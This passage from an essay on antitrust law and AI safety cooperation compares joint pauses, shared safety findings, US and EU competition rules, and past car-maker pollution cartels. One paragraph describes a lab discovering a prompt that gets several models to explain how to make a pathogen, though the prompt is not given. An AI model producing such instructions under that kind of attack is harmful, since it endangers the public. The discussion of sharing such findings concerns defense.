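If such a law did keep a fourth developer out, the risk of catastrophe would be lower under Gan's baseline but higher in Polborn's example. Neither calculation includes the benefits of the audits themselves, which are the main reason to require them. Unlike the Accord, a law would also apply to careless newcomers.

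### What US antitrust law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. An agreement among competitors to limit output usually falls into this group, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court could see a joint pause that way.

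A pause might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI labs because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never dealt with the labs. But he expects that a lab's lawyers might still advise against a pause because it could bring years of litigation.

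The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and an unlawful agreement makes their subscriptions worth 5% less. The actual loss is $120 million a year, and the usual award would be $360 million. The act could cover a joint program to test models for dangerous abilities, but Felstead notes that it excludes agreements that restrict output. It would therefore not protect a joint pause.

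Companies have little official guidance on which collaborations antitrust law allows. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Stanley Woodward, who was then leading the department's Antitrust Division, said in September that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". A lab can also request a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a specific plan.

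Such guidance would not stop private lawsuits or bind state attorneys general. According to the Associated Press, the chatbot subscribers who sued in September accept that each company may slow down alone and object only to an agreement. Public endorsements of an essay are weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that they lost anything. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in a separate case, a federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default-search deals had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. The AI plaintiffs would similarly have to show what better models they would have had without an agreement.

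### Why safety findings are easier to share than a pause

Suppose one lab discovers a prompt that gets several companies' models to explain how to make a pathogen, and it warns its rivals. Each lab fixes its own model and still decides for itself what to build, what to charge and when to release its products. Customers get safer products without any loss of competition. In a joint pause, by contrast, the labs agree on the decisions that antitrust law is meant to keep separate.

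Cybersecurity provides a model for the first case. In 2014 the two federal agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A law passed the next year exempts exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust law if they are for cybersecurity purposes. Some AI findings may already qualify, but Felstead would prefer an explicit exemption. He suspects that legal fears explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models when they evaluated each other's systems in 2025, even though testing before release could have found problems earlier.

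Some topics make a conversation between labs riskier. Mondaq's list includes model capabilities, release dates, investment in training and the pace of innovation. A warning that a model can write a new kind of computer virus is useful for defense, but if it includes the model's release date, rivals also learn something about the sender's plans.

For pauses, the legal risk depends heavily on the design. Drawing on the scheme by Alaga and Schuett, Felstead compares several versions:

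| Design | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Intermediate | One lab's failed test still stops work at other labs |
| The labs sign a formal agreement with one another | High, possibly illegal per se | A court could strike it down |
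| A law requires every lab to stop at a specified danger level | Low, because the labs are obeying the law | Congress has to pass it |

An effective pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other labs, verification and consequences for cheating, but all of these also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

A shared auditor may not solve the problem either. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a case accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through common pricing software. The hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were also giving the software private data. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels a year earlier. An AI auditor that shared one lab's plans with another could create a similar dispute, but one that reported only whether a model had passed its audit would be easier to defend.

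Amodei originally asked only for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, but the broad exemption companies sought by October would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that agencies lack both the authority and the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety. The second objection is a good reason to leave pauses to legislators, who can weigh the two openly.

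### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to slow AI research fits that description closely, and the article can apply to American companies if the agreement affects competition in Europe.

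European law is more flexible than the US per se rule in that companies can try to justify any restrictive agreement. They must prove that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that it restricts no more than necessary, and that substantial competition remains. An agreement to stop research would have trouble meeting the first condition, unless a court accepted that safer development counts as progress. A joint safety-testing program would be much easier to justify.

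The EU also exempts many joint research projects automatically, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The leading AI labs together would probably exceed that, so they would have to justify the project individually.

### When car makers cooperated on pollution

Rivals have worked together on a public danger before, and in two cases authorities accused them of slowing the remedy.

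In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. They had cooperated on pollution control since the 1950s and shared patents without royalties. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment, and to install it only on dates acceptable to all of them.

Independent suppliers had already cast doubt on the car makers' claim that they could not have exhaust controls ready before the 1967 models. California required the controls once the state had approved suitable devices. In 1964 it approved four from independent suppliers, which triggered the requirement for 1966 models, and the car makers then met that date with systems of their own. They settled the federal case in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement barred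 them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and required them to license the shared patents to outsiders without royalties.

The European Commission decided a similar case in July 2021. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings for more than five years about cleaning diesel exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. A car with a larger tank can use more AdBlue and emit less pollution between refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and exchanged sensitive information, which assured each that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

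The Commission objected to only some of what the companies had done. It raised no concerns about a common design for the AdBlue filler neck, shared quality standards for the liquid, or a joint software platform for dosing it. These made the technology easier to use without limiting how well any company could clean its cars' exhaust.

The comparison with a joint AI pause is imperfect because the car makers were accused of holding back safety equipment, while the labs would hold back a dangerous product. The cases are more relevant to the Accord's meetings, which concern safety measures. If the six companies agree on a minimum level of monitoring and remain free to do more, the standard resembles the common filler neck. If they also assure one another that nobody will exceed the minimum, their agreement resembles the one on tank sizes.

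The California episode also suggests that outsiders can improve safety without building frontier models themselves. The suppliers sold pollution-control devices, not cars. Independent companies that test models or sell monitoring tools could similarly show that stricter controls are practical.

### Leaving room for entry

Labs that form an agreement can publish its standards and let any developer help draft them. Newcomers then learn early what they will have to build, and incumbents find it harder to tailor rules to their own products. But attackers can also learn from detailed standards which defenses to expect. Developers can reduce that risk by publishing the requirements while restricting access to dangerous test questions and working attacks.

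A law could give newcomers more time to comply. If duties began only when a developer released a model, an entrant could raise money based on its research before paying for a full audit system. But the July attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test, so controls that start at release would have come too late. A safer compromise is to require basic monitoring during training and phase in the board committee and the full audit.

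Regulators could also guarantee every developer an audit start date, or accept a provisional audit if no established auditor is free. Either measure would spare the entrant in the earlier example the two-month wait that keeps it out, but audits would be shorter or auditors less experienced, at least until more people learned the work.

Limiting exchanges to vulnerabilities, incidents and defenses would keep incumbents from learning one another's plans. It would also make a voluntary slowdown harder to maintain because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms at intermediate levels of danger need to see whether their rivals are still holding back. Independent evaluators could report violations without disclosing the research behind them, though the labs would have to trust the evaluators' judgment.

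If a pause is necessary, a law with a short expiry date would make it easier for new developers to enter the market than a private agreement with no end date. Investors would know when a new developer could resume work, and incumbents could not agree among themselves to extend the pause. But the pause could expire before researchers had solved the problem that caused it. Legislators could allow extensions when independent tests show that the danger remains, but every extension would make a newcomer's costs harder to predict.
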